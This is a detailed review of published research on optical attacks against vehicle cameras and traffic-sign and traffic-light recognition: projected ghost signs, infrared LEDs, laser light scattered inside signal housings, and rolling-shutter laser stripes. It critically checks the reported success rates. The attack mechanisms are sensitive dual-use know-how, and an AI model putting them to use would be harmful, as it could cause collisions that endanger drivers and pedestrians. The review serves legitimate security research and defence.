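The starting figure is also uncertain, because the paper's constants give only about 26 by 26 cells at one metre. Even from that figure, the formula gives roughly 6 by 6 at four metres and 5 by 5 at five. The results at four and five metres therefore show how well patterns of 16 and 4 cells worked, and may understate what the optics would allow.

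### Results without knowledge of the classifier

In the basic version of the attack, the attacker can study the same type of camera but knows nothing about the recognition software. The team trained a neural network to recognise eight kinds of American road sign, which classified 96% of its test images correctly. They then reduced ordinary pictures of signs to the grid sizes above and projected them at the camera.

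The background was a blackboard in the creation tests and a printed road sign in the alteration tests. The researchers cropped the ghost from each recorded image and gave the crop to the network. For comparison, they also added the same low-resolution pictures to the background digitally, without a projector or camera.

| Distance | Grid used | Creation, digital | Creation, real camera | Alteration, digital | Alteration, real camera |
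|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 32 × 32 | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 metres | 16 × 16 | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 metres | 8 × 8 | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 metres | 4 × 4 | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 metres | 2 × 2 | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

With the real camera, the success rate of creation attacks fell from 41% at one metre to 10% at five metres, and that of alteration attacks fell from 33% to 0%. Man and colleagues attribute the lower rates for alteration to the real sign, which was still visible behind the ghost and biased the network towards the correct answer.

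The digital results help separate two causes of failure. At one metre, the digital creation attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the pattern had enough detail. The drop to 41% came from the projector and camera, which changed the pattern's colours and blurred it. Beyond three metres, the lack of detail also became a serious problem, and even the digital rate fell from 80% to 36%.

The creation rates at four and five metres, 15% and 10%, are also close to the 12.5% expected if the network picked one of eight signs at random. They are therefore little evidence that the projected pictures had the intended effect. The basic creation attack clearly worked only up to three metres.

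### What knowledge of the classifier added

In a second set of experiments, the attacker also knew the network's structure and internal weights. The team had a computer design patterns for that network using this knowledge and a model of how the projector and camera distort colours. At high resolution, some patterns still resembled signs, with visible bars or circles, while the coarsest patterns were four coloured squares.

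In simulation, these patterns produced the chosen sign in every creation test, even with only four cells. With the real camera, creation succeeded 100% of the time at one metre and somewhat less often at longer distances. The full version of the paper describes these rates as four times those of the basic attack. That is possible at four and five metres but not at one metre, where the basic rate was already 41%.

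Alteration also improved, but it still succeeded less often than creation, especially at three metres and beyond. The real sign still influenced the network, and the ghost did not line up with it perfectly. In a simulation with 8 by 8 grids, alteration succeeded 75% of the time overall. For most pairs of signs it worked either every time or never, and the school sign was the hardest to imitate.

The attack with four coloured squares succeeded partly because of how the test was designed. The network could choose only among eight road signs, so it classified every image as one of them. A system with a "not a sign" option might have rejected the same pattern.

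Simulations with Inception V3, a much larger network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object, support this reading. With that network, a pattern has to favour the chosen label over many more alternatives. Grids of at least 15 by 15 cells produced the chosen label almost every time, but success fell sharply at 10 by 10 and below. Untargeted attacks needed far less detail. A single patch of colour worked about half the time, and a 3 by 3 grid worked every time.

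These results are for an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier, which would be hard to obtain for a commercial vehicle. Earlier research on image classifiers found that patterns designed for one network could be used against another. Man and colleagues suggest that this could also be true of their attack, but they do not report testing it.

### Results outdoors and on other cameras

For an outdoor test, the team put the camera on the bonnet of a car facing a stop sign, about four metres from the projector. They projected patterns designed with knowledge of the classifier and used the laboratory colour model without adjusting it.

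At noon, in about 40,000 lux of ambient light, the attack never worked. It succeeded 51% of the time at dusk, in about 4,000 lux, and 42.9% of the time at night with the car's headlights on. Another version of the paper lists the light levels as about 80,000 lux at noon and 40,000 lux at dusk. The attack clearly fails in strong sunlight, but because the two versions disagree, it is uncertain at what light level it starts to work.

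Success rates varied widely between signs, which the averages do not show. At dusk and at night, every attempt to make the network report the stop sign as a yield sign, an added-lane sign or a pedestrian-crossing sign succeeded. The test had seven possible false labels for a stop sign, and the night average of 42.9% is three sevenths. If the averages give all seven labels equal weight, the other four changes never worked at night and worked only about 14% of the time at dusk.

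The overall success rate was slightly lower at night than at dusk, even though the exposure ratio predicts a much darker background at night for the same injected light. The paper does not explain the difference.

The team also tried creation attacks on a second camera, which had a simpler lens and a smaller aperture. It could record only a 16 by 16 pattern at one metre. The success rate was 75% at one metre, 46.25% at two, 33.75% at three and 12.5% at four, the last being the same as random guessing among eight signs.

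The researchers could not enable automatic exposure on this camera. The attack can therefore work without any change in exposure, at least against a dark background, where saturation is less of a problem. The lower success rates do not show how much automatic exposure contributes, because the lens and pattern resolution also changed and the team had not adapted its colour model to the new camera.

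A third test used a Ring indoor security camera. The team displayed six pictures, including ones of sunglasses and a sweatshirt, on a monitor and projected 3 by 3 patterns at the camera from one metre away. Inception V3 misclassified all six, with labels such as "geyser" and "jellyfish". These attacks were untargeted, so the result is weaker than those for road signs.

### From a cropped image to a moving car

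In the main road-sign tests, the researchers selected the part of the image that contained the ghost. On a vehicle, a detector would first have to find the false sign, or include the ghost when it cropped a real one. The YOLOv3 photograph shows that a detector can mistake a projected stop sign for a real one, but Man and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2023), a journal paper by the same three researchers, covers both object detection and classification. They again tested three cameras in different environments, and report success rates of up to 100%, depending on distance, including for targeted attacks. They also present a method for detecting ghosts that overlap recognised objects. The 100% figure is a best case and does not show how well the attack works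 at the distances at which a car normally recognises a sign.

Movement also makes an alteration attack difficult, because the ghost has to cover almost the whole sign. As the car moves, the ghost shifts with the projector's position in the image, while the real sign follows a different path. Man and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker would have to track the camera accurately, or the ghost would cover the sign only occasionally. A creation attack does not have to match a real sign's position, but the false sign still has to appear somewhere plausible.

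The attacker also has little time at this range. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour goes from five metres away from a projector to one metre away in about 0.3 seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second records about nine frames in that time, and the pattern's resolution changes throughout. The attacker would have longer if the car were slow or stationary.

Man and colleagues argue that even a few altered frames can cause a wrong action. This depends on whether the vehicle acts on those frames immediately or waits for later ones to confirm the sign. They also note that software could flag objects that appear suddenly as suspicious, which would make such a brief attack harder.

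## False lamps made with infrared LEDs and scattered laser light

A projected ghost has to appear in a plausible part of the image and keep a recognisable shape. Two other experiments avoided both difficulties by making the false light come out of a traffic light's housing, where software normally detects lamps. For their 2021 test with a Tesla Model 3, Wang and colleagues put infrared LEDs in a model traffic light. *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues, 2024) describes shining lasers at a real traffic light, whose internal reflectors scattered the light and made an unlit lamp appear to be on.

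### A red signal on a Tesla's screen

Wang and colleagues could not modify a working traffic light on a public road, so they built the LEDs into a model traffic light 31 centimetres along its longest side. The Tesla's screen, which shows the driver what the car has recognised, displayed a traffic light with its red lamp lit, although a person looking at the model saw no red light. This happened because the camera records infrared as a colour close to red. At the highest power tested, the screen also displayed a stop line.

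The car recognised the false signal from farther away as the power of the LEDs increased, up to about 10 metres at the highest power. Sato and colleagues later gave 12 metres for the same study. At the lowest powers, the car did not report a signal at any distance, which is evidence that the infrared light caused the result, because the shape of the model alone was not enough.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds and needs roughly 12 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard at once. A false red light that appears at that distance could make the car brake, but the car would pass the light before it stopped. A ten-metre range is more relevant to slow traffic and to cars already waiting at a junction.

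The model was also much smaller than a real signal. A full-size traffic light with three lamps is about a metre tall, so the model at 10 metres takes up about as much of the image as a real signal at 30 metres. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Tesla does not check a traffic light's size. It could not do so from a single image, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Software can tell them apart by comparing images as the car moves, but the paper does not give the car's speed in this test, so it is unclear whether the Tesla could have done this.

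Wang and colleagues give no success rate or number of trials for the false signal. They report what appeared on the screen but not whether the car braked. They tested only one Tesla model, with software from 2021 or earlier, and worked mainly at night. They write that sunlight, which contains a great deal of infrared, made the results unpredictable. The experiment is good evidence that this car could display a false red signal under those conditions, but it does not show whether a Tesla with current software would do the same.

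### Who can see near-infrared light

The team also surveyed 100 men and 100 women aged 18 to 50. Three of the men and four of the women could see light beyond 780 nanometres. Nobody could see light beyond 900 nanometres, but a sample of 200 could miss rare exceptions. If 1.5% of people could see such light, about one in twenty samples of that size would include none of them.

The Tesla experiments mostly used light between 780 and 850 nanometres, which is part of the range that seven people in the survey could see. If the survey is representative, three or four in every hundred people at a junction might notice the false lamp. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the light as invisible throughout their experiments.

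The paper attributes the exceptions to an unusual nonlinear response of the eye's receptors to infrared light. A simpler explanation is that the eye's sensitivity fades gradually beyond 700 nanometres, so a strong enough source still looks dimly red. Whether people saw the light would then depend on how bright it was and how dark the surroundings were, and the paper gives neither for the survey.

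### False objects and a false position

In another trial, Wang and colleagues used infrared LEDs on a drone in front of the Tesla. One vehicle was ahead of the car, but the screen showed a saloon, a truck and a pedestrian. The team suggests that the software mistook the LEDs for a vehicle's rear lamps. This could explain an extra vehicle but not the pedestrian.

The evidence is weaker here than for the traffic light. The team compared the display with one recorded without an attack, but does not describe a trial with the drone present and its LEDs off. A drone hovering in front of a car is an unusual object and may itself have contributed to the false reports. The trial was also more complicated because the Tesla combines images from three forward cameras. People in other vehicles could have seen the drone, and its noise reached about 65 decibels, roughly as loud as conversation.

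In a third experiment, the team drove a Lincoln research car at 6 to 8 kilometres per hour through an indoor car park, where it had no satellite positioning. The software estimated the car's movement by finding distinctive points in one image and looking for them in later ones. Blinking infrared LEDs around the car park added many bright points that looked alike, and the software matched the wrong ones. The calculated path broke into pieces, and part of it led up into the sky.

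By the team's count, the car needed six interventions in about 430 metres. Outdoors, satellite positioning could have corrected some of the errors. The attack also required LEDs throughout the car park, whereas the false traffic light needed only one housing.

### How a laser lights an unlit lamp

The laser experiment used a traffic light with three lamps, each with an incandescent bulb, a reflector behind it and a coloured lens in front. The bulb gives off yellowish light, and the lens removes the unwanted colours. The green lamp has a blue lens, because yellowish light looks green after passing through it.

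The reflector is designed to send as much of the bulb's light as possible towards the road, but it also reflects light from outside. A laser beam enters through the coloured lens, strikes the reflector and scatters inside the housing. Some of the light leaves through the lens in many directions, so the lens glows much as it would with the bulb on. Low sunlight can produce a similar false glow, which traffic engineers call sun phantom.

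The coloured lens limits which lasers work, because the light has to cross it twice:

share of light remaining after the lens = share that passes in one crossing × share that passes in one crossing

A visible laser can light a lamp of a similar colour but hardly any other, because its light passes through the coloured lens on the way in and again on the way out. If a red lens lets through 60% of a red laser's light, 36% remains after both passes, before any losses inside the housing. If the same lens lets through 5% of a green laser's light, only 0.25% remains. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that infrared light passed through the lenses of all three lamps, much as it passes through the colour filters on a camera's pixels.

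As with light cast on a road sign, the attacker does not have to follow a moving car. But the laser can only add light, so if the real signal is red, the red lamp stays on and the camera records two lit lamps in the same housing. The software then has to assign one label to a combination that rarely occurs in normal traffic.

### Results with three recognition systems

Bhupathiraju and colleagues fed their camera images to three programs that classify traffic lights. Two came from the open-source driving software Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The team trained the third on LISA, a collection of American traffic-light images. All three classified the signal correctly before the team turned on the laser.

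The first tests took place in a dimly lit room, with the camera five metres from the traffic light. The table shows the label each program gave once the laser was on. Where the team tried the laser on more than one lamp, the table gives the most serious change.

| Program | Red signal, infrared laser | Red signal, green laser | Green signal, infrared laser | Green signal, red laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
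| Apollo | Green | Green | Green (correct) | Red |
| Autoware | Red (correct) | Red with a direction | Red with a direction | Red with a direction |
| LISA network | Green | Red (correct) | Red | Red |

The change from red to green is the most dangerous, because a car could enter a junction while other traffic is crossing. It happened in Apollo with either laser and in the LISA network only with infrared. Autoware never changed red to green in these tests, although a green laser changed its label from red to a combination of red and right turn. Bhupathiraju and colleagues write that a green laser turned red into green in all three programs, but their tables show this only for Apollo.

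A false red was easier to produce. All three programs classified a green signal as some form of red when the team used a red laser. This error would more often cause an unnecessary stop than a collision at the junction, though sudden braking can also be dangerous.

Infrared light looks reddish to an unfiltered camera, but Apollo and the LISA network reported green when it came from the green lamp, even when the traffic light was switched off. Their output evidently depended on the position of the lit lamp as well as its colour. Autoware reported a form of red for the same image.

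When the traffic light was switched off, so that no real signal was lit alongside the false one, all three programs reported red when a red laser lit the red lamp and green when a green laser lit the green lamp. A false green would be especially misleading during a power cut, when drivers have to give way to one another.

Each result is a single label from a controlled set-up, so the results show which changes were possible but not how reliably they occurred. The team used one traffic light, placed about a metre above the floor. It did not test LED signals, which have an array of small lights instead of a single bulb. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say incandescent signals are still widespread, but one of the two sources they cite for the slow switch to LEDs dates from 2009.

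### The moving camera and the 25-metre range

The study's success rates come from a separate indoor test. The team moved the camera towards the traffic light, from 20 metres to 5 metres away, while an infrared laser lit one of the lamps. The LISA network classified a green signal as red in 100% of the frames and a red signal as green in 86%. These percentages apply only to that network, which the team had trained, because the test did not include Apollo or Autoware.

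The camera took about 21 seconds to cover the 15 metres at 2.6 kilometres per hour. A car at 50 kilometres per hour would take just over a second. The slow approach produced many frames, but neighbouring frames look almost alike, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate attempts. The paper does not give the number of approaches.

The camera may also have made the green signal easier to change. It had no infrared filter and recorded the real green lamp as blue. The LISA network still recognised this lamp correctly without the laser, but an unfamiliar colour may have lowered its confidence. The team did not repeat the test with a filtered camera and a visible laser, which would have helped check this explanation.

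The room was lit at 110 lux, far dimmer than daylight. Bhupathiraju and colleagues expect the required laser power to rise in proportion to the surrounding light, and they left outdoor tests for later work. Their infrared laser was already in a class that can injure eyes, so they wore protective equipment and worked only in controlled indoor conditions.

The reported range of 25 metres is the distance between the laser and the traffic light. The camera was 10 metres from the traffic light. Because the 25 metres is not the distance at which a car would recognise the false lamp, it cannot be compared directly with the 10 metres in the Tesla experiment. The team describes running the 25-metre test only with the LISA network, but later summarises it as a result for all three programs.

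A laser beam spreads much less than LED light, so it is plausible that distance from the traffic light mattered little indoors. Hitting the right lamp is harder from far away, especially when the attacker cannot see the beam, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

Wang and colleagues used a complete production car but published no success rate, while Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured success rates using a separate camera and software that was not driving a vehicle. Neither team reports that a car drove through a red light or stopped at a false one.

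### Infrared filtering in cars on sale in 2025 and 2026

The Tesla result and the infrared laser results apply only to cameras that record infrared. Kühr and colleagues used the same sensor with and without an infrared-cut filter, and their infrared display disappeared from the filtered image. A filter would not stop a visible laser from lighting a lamp, but drivers could see that lamp too.

Tesla has changed its cameras since the 2021 experiment. Tesla North's *Tesla Might Be Swapping Cameras* (2025) reports that the company has used a five-megapixel Sony sensor, the IMX963, since early 2023. A comparison in Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* suggests that the lens and colour filters changed too.

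| Feature | Older cars (Hardware 3) | Newer cars (Hardware 4, also called AI4) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 1.2 megapixels | About 5 megapixels |
| Colour mosaic | RCCC | RGGB |
| Lens coating | "Standard" | "Deep Red IR Cut / Anti-Glare" |

If this is correct, the 2021 result is less likely to occur in a newer Tesla, because the coating would block much of the LEDs' light and the RGGB mosaic separates colours better. Wang and colleagues appear to accept that a camera with this mosaic could tell the false signal from a real red one, but they dismissed this because forward cameras did not use the mosaic at the time.

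The comparison is weak evidence. It does not come from Tesla or give the share of infrared that the coating blocks. It lists the newer sensor as a Sony IMX490, marked as an estimate, but the article itself names the IMX963. It also lists the older mosaic as RCCC, whereas Wang and colleagues list RCCB for the Model 3's front and side cameras.

Tesla may be changing its cameras again. Both outlets report that an independent researcher found a reference in the company's software to an unfamiliar sensor, the IMX00N. Electrek had no specifications for it, so the type of sensor in some 2026 cars is uncertain. Electrek also says the newer camera hardware cannot be fitted to Hardware 3 cars, so many of the older cameras will probably stay in use as long as the cars do.

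Less is known about other makes. In the slides for their 2024 study, Sato and colleagues write that they confirmed that a commercially available car with automated driving had no infrared filter, but they do not name the car. Besides the Mobileye and Mercedes systems already mentioned, Zimmer and colleagues name a recent camera module from the supplier e-con Systems that has no filter. They experimented on separate cameras and did not check the camera of any production car. They sent their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chipmaker OnSemi.

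Zimmer and colleagues' broader claim, that most modern vehicles often lack filters, has less support. They cite the 2021 Tesla experiment and the survey by Li and colleagues, but that survey describes a typical colour camera as having an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor. It is therefore risky to assume that most cars sold in 2025 and 2026 would record an infrared lamp as the Tesla did, although the survey's description does not establish that any particular car has a filter.

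## Laser stripes that change a traffic light's colour

A laser shone at a traffic light can make a second lamp glow, but the real lamp stays lit beside it. For *Rolling Colors*, Yan and colleagues instead shone a laser into the camera, which laid a coloured stripe over the part of the image containing the traffic light. Recognition software then reported some red lights as green and some green lights as red. They counted the attack as a success only when the software reported the opposite colour, which makes it a targeted alteration attack.

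The team tested the attack first on edited photographs, then with real cameras on a rooftop, and finally with a moving car on a closed field. Success rates differed greatly between these stages.

### How a pulse becomes a stripe

Laser light that enters a lens spreads across much of the sensor, so a steady beam tints the whole image. With a rolling shutter, however, only the rows collecting light at that moment record a brief pulse. The pulse therefore adds a horizontal stripe in the laser's colour to the image.

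Daylight affects how narrow and strong the stripe can be. In dim conditions the camera exposes each row for longer, so more rows collect light at once and the same pulse marks a broader band. Köhler and colleagues, who studied the same weakness, found that this makes fine stripes impossible in poor light. In bright light each row collects light only briefly, which can make the stripe fainter. Yan and colleagues do not report the light levels in their tests, so it is unclear how well their results apply at night.

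The stripe has to change the lamp's colour while leaving the traffic light recognisable. Yan and colleagues tested this with the object detector YOLOv4 and stripes of many widths and positions. When the edge of a stripe cut across the traffic light, the detector's confidence that a light was there fell sharply, which the team attributes to a break in the light's outline. Very broad stripes also lowered its confidence. In either case, the detector may report no traffic light.

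Moving stripes also kept changing the contrast in the area the test camera used for focusing, so the camera refocused repeatedly and the background blurred. A fixed-focus camera would not react this way.

### Why added green light does not simply turn red into green

The red of a real lamp remains in the image under a green stripe. Suppose again that the red, green and blue channels record 10%, 60% and 10% of a green laser's light. A lit red lamp has values of 200, 50 and 10 in those channels, and the dark housing around it has 20 in each.

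| Strength of green light | Lit red lamp (red, green, blue) | Dark housing (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200, 50, 10: red | 20, 20, 20: nearly black |
| 200 | 220, 170, 30: amber | 40, 140, 40: green |
| 1,000 | 255, 255, 110: yellow | 120, 255, 120: pale green |
| 3,000 | 255, 255, 255: white | 255, 255, 255: white |

In this example, the lamp turns amber, then yellow, then white, but never green. The housing turns green, including the place where the green lamp would light up. Software that reports a green signal here must be responding partly to the colour around the lit lamp.

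A fainter lamp is easier to recolour. If its red, green and blue values are 80, 20 and 10, green light with a strength of 200 changes them to 100, 140 and 30, a yellowish green. The result of an experiment therefore depends on the traffic light's brightness, which Yan and colleagues do not report.

In an early test with Apollo, the team found that a red laser made the software classify a green light as red across a continuous range of laser strengths. A green laser aimed at a red light worked at some strengths and failed at others, with no dependable range. Colour mixing does not explain this difference, because red and green add up to yellow in both cases. The software may weight the two colours differently, but the team did not investigate this.

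### Simulated stripes on driving photographs

Yan and colleagues first added simulated stripes to 240 street photographs, which contained 250 green and 248 red lights that Apollo had recognised correctly. They tried a range of laser strengths on each light and kept the most successful attack. Apollo misclassified 45 of the red lights as green, about 18%, and 86 of the green lights as red, or 34.4%. With one setting for every photograph, the highest rates were 14.5% for red lights and 26.8% for green.

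These rates are modest for such favourable conditions. The stripe was simulated, so it was always in the right place without anyone aiming a laser, and the team could try again with a different strength. Even so, most of the traffic lights kept their colour or disappeared from Apollo's output.

### Five stationary cameras

The next tests used real lasers, a real traffic light and five cameras on a rooftop. The traffic light stood 5 to 15 metres from the camera, and its position in the image and the direction it faced varied. The team ran the images through Apollo and an open-source network built for the Nexar traffic-light recognition challenge. Apollo normally uses a detailed map to locate the area of the image that should contain a traffic light. The team had no such map, so they marked the area by hand.

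| Camera | Apollo, red to green | Apollo, green to red | Nexar, red to green | Nexar, green to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR0132AT test board | 31.67% | 73.33% | 28.33% | 99.17% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32.47% | 17.24% | 14.77% | 64.00% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15.38% | 39.13% | 1.23% | 21.31% |
| OPPO K3 phone | 4.44% | 32.22% | 59.55% | 45.21% |
| OpenMV H7 board | 17.39% | 47.37% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 20.27% | 41.86% | 20.78% | 65.94% |

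Yan and colleagues give average success rates of 20.53% for red to green and 44.95% for green to red. The second figure appears to be a mistake, because the two green-to-red rates, 41.86% and 65.94%, average 53.90%. The printed figure is the average of 41.86% and 48.04%, and 48.04% is how often the Nexar network failed to detect a red light. The green-to-red attack was therefore more successful in these tests than the paper's average suggests.

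The paper's printed rates for lights that the software stopped detecting contain a similar mix-up. According to its table, the stripe made the software miss the red light in 40.4% of cases and the green light in 34.6%. The software was thus about twice as likely to miss a red light as to mistake it for green.

The AR0132AT board was the most affected camera overall. Averaged over the two programs, its rates were 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red. The paper's abstract calls these the maximum success rates, but the OPPO phone's average for red to green was slightly higher, at 32.0%. That average combines 4.44% with Apollo and 59.55% with the Nexar network. With the OpenMV camera and the Nexar network, every green light became red, and every red light went undetected.

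Such differences make it hard to call a camera vulnerable without naming the software that processes its images. Yan and colleagues' statement that changing green to red was easier for every camera and both programs is true only of the averages. Changing red to green was easier in two of the ten combinations, the Xiaomi dashcam with Apollo and the OPPO phone with the Nexar network.

The number of trials is also uncertain. The team describes 120 arrangements of the traffic light for each colour. The percentages for the AR0132AT board are consistent with 120 trials, but many of the others are not. For example, 17.39% of 120 is 20.9, which is not a whole number of successes. The researchers presumably left out arrangements in which the software had failed even without the laser. If so, some rates come from far fewer trials, yet the averages weight all five cameras equally.

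At greater distances from the traffic light, the attack succeeded less often and the software more often failed to detect the light at all. Success also depended on where the light appeared in the image, because the stripe was brighter on the side nearer the laser. On that side the stripe tended to prevent detection, while on the far side it was often too weak to change the colour. Yan and colleagues also report an average success rate above 90% at less than 10 metres, but they do not specify which cameras or colours this covers. The figure is hard to reconcile with an average of only 20.53% for changing red to green.

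All these distances need converting, because the test lamps were 10 centimetres across. The team compares them with a normal 20-centimetre lamp, which would look the same size at twice the distance. A success at 25 metres therefore corresponds to 50 metres on a road, or 75 metres if the real lamp is 30 centimetres across. The conversion is sound for the lamp's size in the image, but it does not apply to the distance between the laser and the camera, which was up to 35 metres in the stationary tests.

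### The link to Tesla

Yan and colleagues label the AR0132AT board "Tesla" in their results and write that one of their five cameras is used on Tesla vehicles. They tested a development board with its own lens, and their evidence that Tesla used this sensor is two internet forum threads. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *L-HAWK*, a later laser study.

Other evidence suggests that at least some cars have a different sensor. 42HOW's *disassembly of a triple camera module* (2020), an article on a Chinese car-industry site, lists three AR0136A sensors in Tesla's front camera unit. The manufacturer's announcement, *ON Semiconductor’s Latest BSI Technology Delivers Best-in-Class Performance for Automotive ADAS* (Edge AI and Vision Alliance), introduces the AR0136AT as a newer design that records near-infrared better than the AR0132AT. The forum users may still have been right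 about some cars, since Tesla could have used different sensors in different years.

The newer sensor also has a rolling shutter, according to onsemi's *1.2 MP 1/3" CMOS Image Sensor*, so a laser could in principle produce stripes in its images. But the rates of 30% and 86.25% do not apply to a Tesla. The car has different recognition software, and its older cameras reportedly had an RCCC or RCCB colour mosaic, while the team modelled a camera with the ordinary Bayer pattern. With a different mosaic, the same laser could produce a different colour.

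### A laser inside the moving car

The tests on a moving car had two parts. In the first, the team mounted the laser inside the car, where it could shine into the camera throughout the drive, which removed the problem of aiming. The car drove towards or away from a traffic light at 5 to 20 kilometres per hour, starting about 30 metres from it.

The attack succeeded in 23 of 27 trials, or 85.2%. A trial counted as a success if Apollo reported the false colour over consecutive frames, but Yan and colleagues do not give the minimum number of frames or separate results for the two colours. In the best trial for each colour, the false report lasted for more than a second, during which a car travelling at 20 kilometres per hour would cover at least 5.6 metres.

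For the recognition software, these speeds are effectively higher, because a half-size traffic light approached at 20 kilometres per hour grows in the image just as a full-size one does at 40. But someone aiming a laser from outside still has to track a car moving at only 20 kilometres per hour.

### A laser at the roadside

In the second part, a researcher stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and aimed the laser by hand at a camera behind the windscreen. The laser was powerful enough to injure eyes, so the team worked on a closed field and took safety precautions.

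Yan and colleagues report that the laser reached the camera continuously in 77 of 88 trials, which they give as 89.8%. But 77 of 88 is 87.5%, and 89.8% would match 79 successes. Either the count or the percentage is wrong, though the difference is small.

The software reported the false colour in 25 of 88 trials (28.4%), compared with 85.2% for the laser inside the car. It reported red as green in 16 of 38 trials (42.1%) and green as red in 9 of 50 (18%).

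The team attributes the drop to unsteady aiming, but that seems to be only part of the reason. If the attack had worked in 85.2% of the 77 trials in which the laser stayed on the camera, it would have succeeded about 66 times instead of 25. The beam may have stayed on the lens while its strength at the sensor varied. The stripe may also have missed the traffic light in the image, or been too faint at that distance.

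The easier colour change was also reversed at the roadside. With stationary cameras, green to red succeeded more often on average, but at the roadside red to green succeeded more than twice as often as green to red. If the trials were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. The paper does not explain the reversal. The daylight, the strength of the laser at the camera or other conditions could have differed between the two sets of trials.

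The reversal matters because reporting a red light as green is the more dangerous error, and it had looked unlikely in the stationary tests. In its summary of the experiments, *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) calls the green-to-red attack the stronger of the two, but this was not true in the trials that most resembled a real attack.

### The driving simulation

Yan and colleagues did not have a self-driving car to test, so they studied the consequences in LGSVL, a driving simulator, with Apollo in control. They changed the colour of a virtual traffic light to match the best results from the earlier tests. Apollo began to brake or move off less than half a second after it detected the change. In some runs the simulated car drove through a red light and hit crossing traffic, and in others it stopped suddenly in the middle of the junction.

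The simulation is good evidence that this version of Apollo would act on a false colour that lasted about a second, but it does not estimate how often that would happen. The team replayed only its best results and does not report how long the false colour lasted in the other successful trials. The virtual light itself changed colour, so the simulation left out the laser, the camera and the difficulty of keeping the stripe in place.

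A system that checks its results more thoroughly could be harder to fool. Pavlitska and colleagues put printed patches below a traffic light to try to change the colour reported, first by a single network and then by a research car. The car's software compared several frames, used a detailed map and considered all the traffic lights at a junction. When the patch affected only one of several lights, the software still chose the correct action. At a junction with a single light, the car sometimes drove on at red, depending on the weather and the distance.

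These tests did not use lasers, and one of the safeguards might help less against a laser stripe. A patch affects the traffic light above it, while a stripe crosses the image from side to side and could tint several lights at the same height.

### Stripes that hide objects

Köhler and colleagues used many narrow stripes in each image to hide cars, people and other objects from detection software. They first placed a printed picture of a busy junction in front of eight cameras. A flickering laser produced stripes in the images from all seven cameras with a rolling shutter. These included webcams, security cameras and a phone, but no car cameras. The eighth camera had a global shutter and showed no stripes, although a laser could still blind it.

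For the main test, the team recorded laser stripes in a dark enclosure and digitally added them to 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, producing about seven million altered frames. The headline figure of 75% of objects hidden is for SSD, a detector designed for speed. The paper also reports rates of up to 90% for SSD and 65% for Faster R-CNN, a slower and more accurate detector. Those rates used the longer of two exposure times, the one the test camera had set on a cloudy day.

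An object counted as hidden if no box in the altered image overlapped its original box by more than half. A car that the detector still found but boxed in the wrong place could therefore count as hidden. The added stripes also could not trigger the camera's automatic exposure or focus, as a real laser might. The results are strong evidence that such stripes disrupt detection software, but weaker evidence of how often a laser would hide an object from a moving car's camera.

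The attack in *Rolling Colors* differs from that of Köhler and colleagues mainly in needing a precisely placed stripe. Köhler and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the camera's images, so their stripes land in random places. That is good enough for disrupting the whole image, but changing a traffic light's colour requires a stripe to cover the lamp. If one stripe takes up a tenth of the image's height and lands at random in each frame, it covers the lamp in at most a tenth of the frames, and in three given frames in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

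Yan and colleagues accept that an attacker without access to the images cannot predict exactly where the stripe will fall. They argue that a slowly drifting stripe could still cover the traffic light for a few seconds, but they do not report a separate test of this. They also do not say whether the researchers at the roadside could see the camera's output. Pavlitska and colleagues list synchronising with the camera and tracking the car among the attack's requirements. Domeke and colleagues add that rolling-shutter attacks depend on studying the particular camera beforehand. As a defence, Yan and colleagues propose exposing the rows in random order to scatter the stripe.

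The two attacks may also differ in how easily software can detect them. Köhler and colleagues compared consecutive frames and set an alarm threshold that normal driving never triggered. One common measure of image change caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks. A small addition to the detection network did much better, correctly classifying at least 98.8% of 3,560 test frames as normal or altered. However, the stripes in the training and test images came from the same camera, and the team did not test the single coloured stripe that Yan and colleagues used.

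### A stripe combined with a printed patch

Liu and colleagues used laser stripes to make a printed patch affect only a chosen car. They designed the patch to have no effect on detection software until a stripe appears over it in that car's camera image. The stripe therefore does not have to imitate a signal by itself, but the attacker must first place the patch at the roadside. In driving tests, they targeted objects such as stop signs, not the colour of a traffic light.

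The study's headline success rate is 91.9%, with the laser 50 metres from a car moving at 5 kilometres per hour. This is the average for attacks that hide an object and attacks that create one. It excludes attacks that change an object's label, which worked less well. The rate is based on only the most successful run of 50 consecutive frames out of about 300.

The length of that run strongly affects the success rate. When the team tried to make Faster R-CNN report a false object, the rate was 50% for the best 50 frames, 25% for the best 100 and 16.7% for the best 150. Each rate corresponds to 25 successful frames. In a separate test at 50 kilometres per hour, Liu and colleagues counted all the usable frames, and the success rate averaged 56% across the three kinds of attack.

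## Road signs altered by infrared light

Someone who shines a laser into a car's camera has to follow the car with the beam. Three other studies avoided this by using near-infrared light, which drivers cannot normally see, to change how a road sign looks to the camera. In 2024 Sato and colleagues reflected an infrared laser off real signs. In September 2025 Zimmer and colleagues described using an infrared lamp to cast a pattern onto the sign. In June 2026 Kühr and colleagues described a spinning display of infrared LEDs placed in front of the sign.

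All three teams used cameras without an infrared-cut filter, and none tested a production car's own recognition system. Their definitions of success also differ.

| | Reflected laser (2024) | Patterned lamp (2025) | Spinning display (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the light | Onto the sign, then to the camera | Onto the sign, then to the camera | From in front of the sign straight to the camera |
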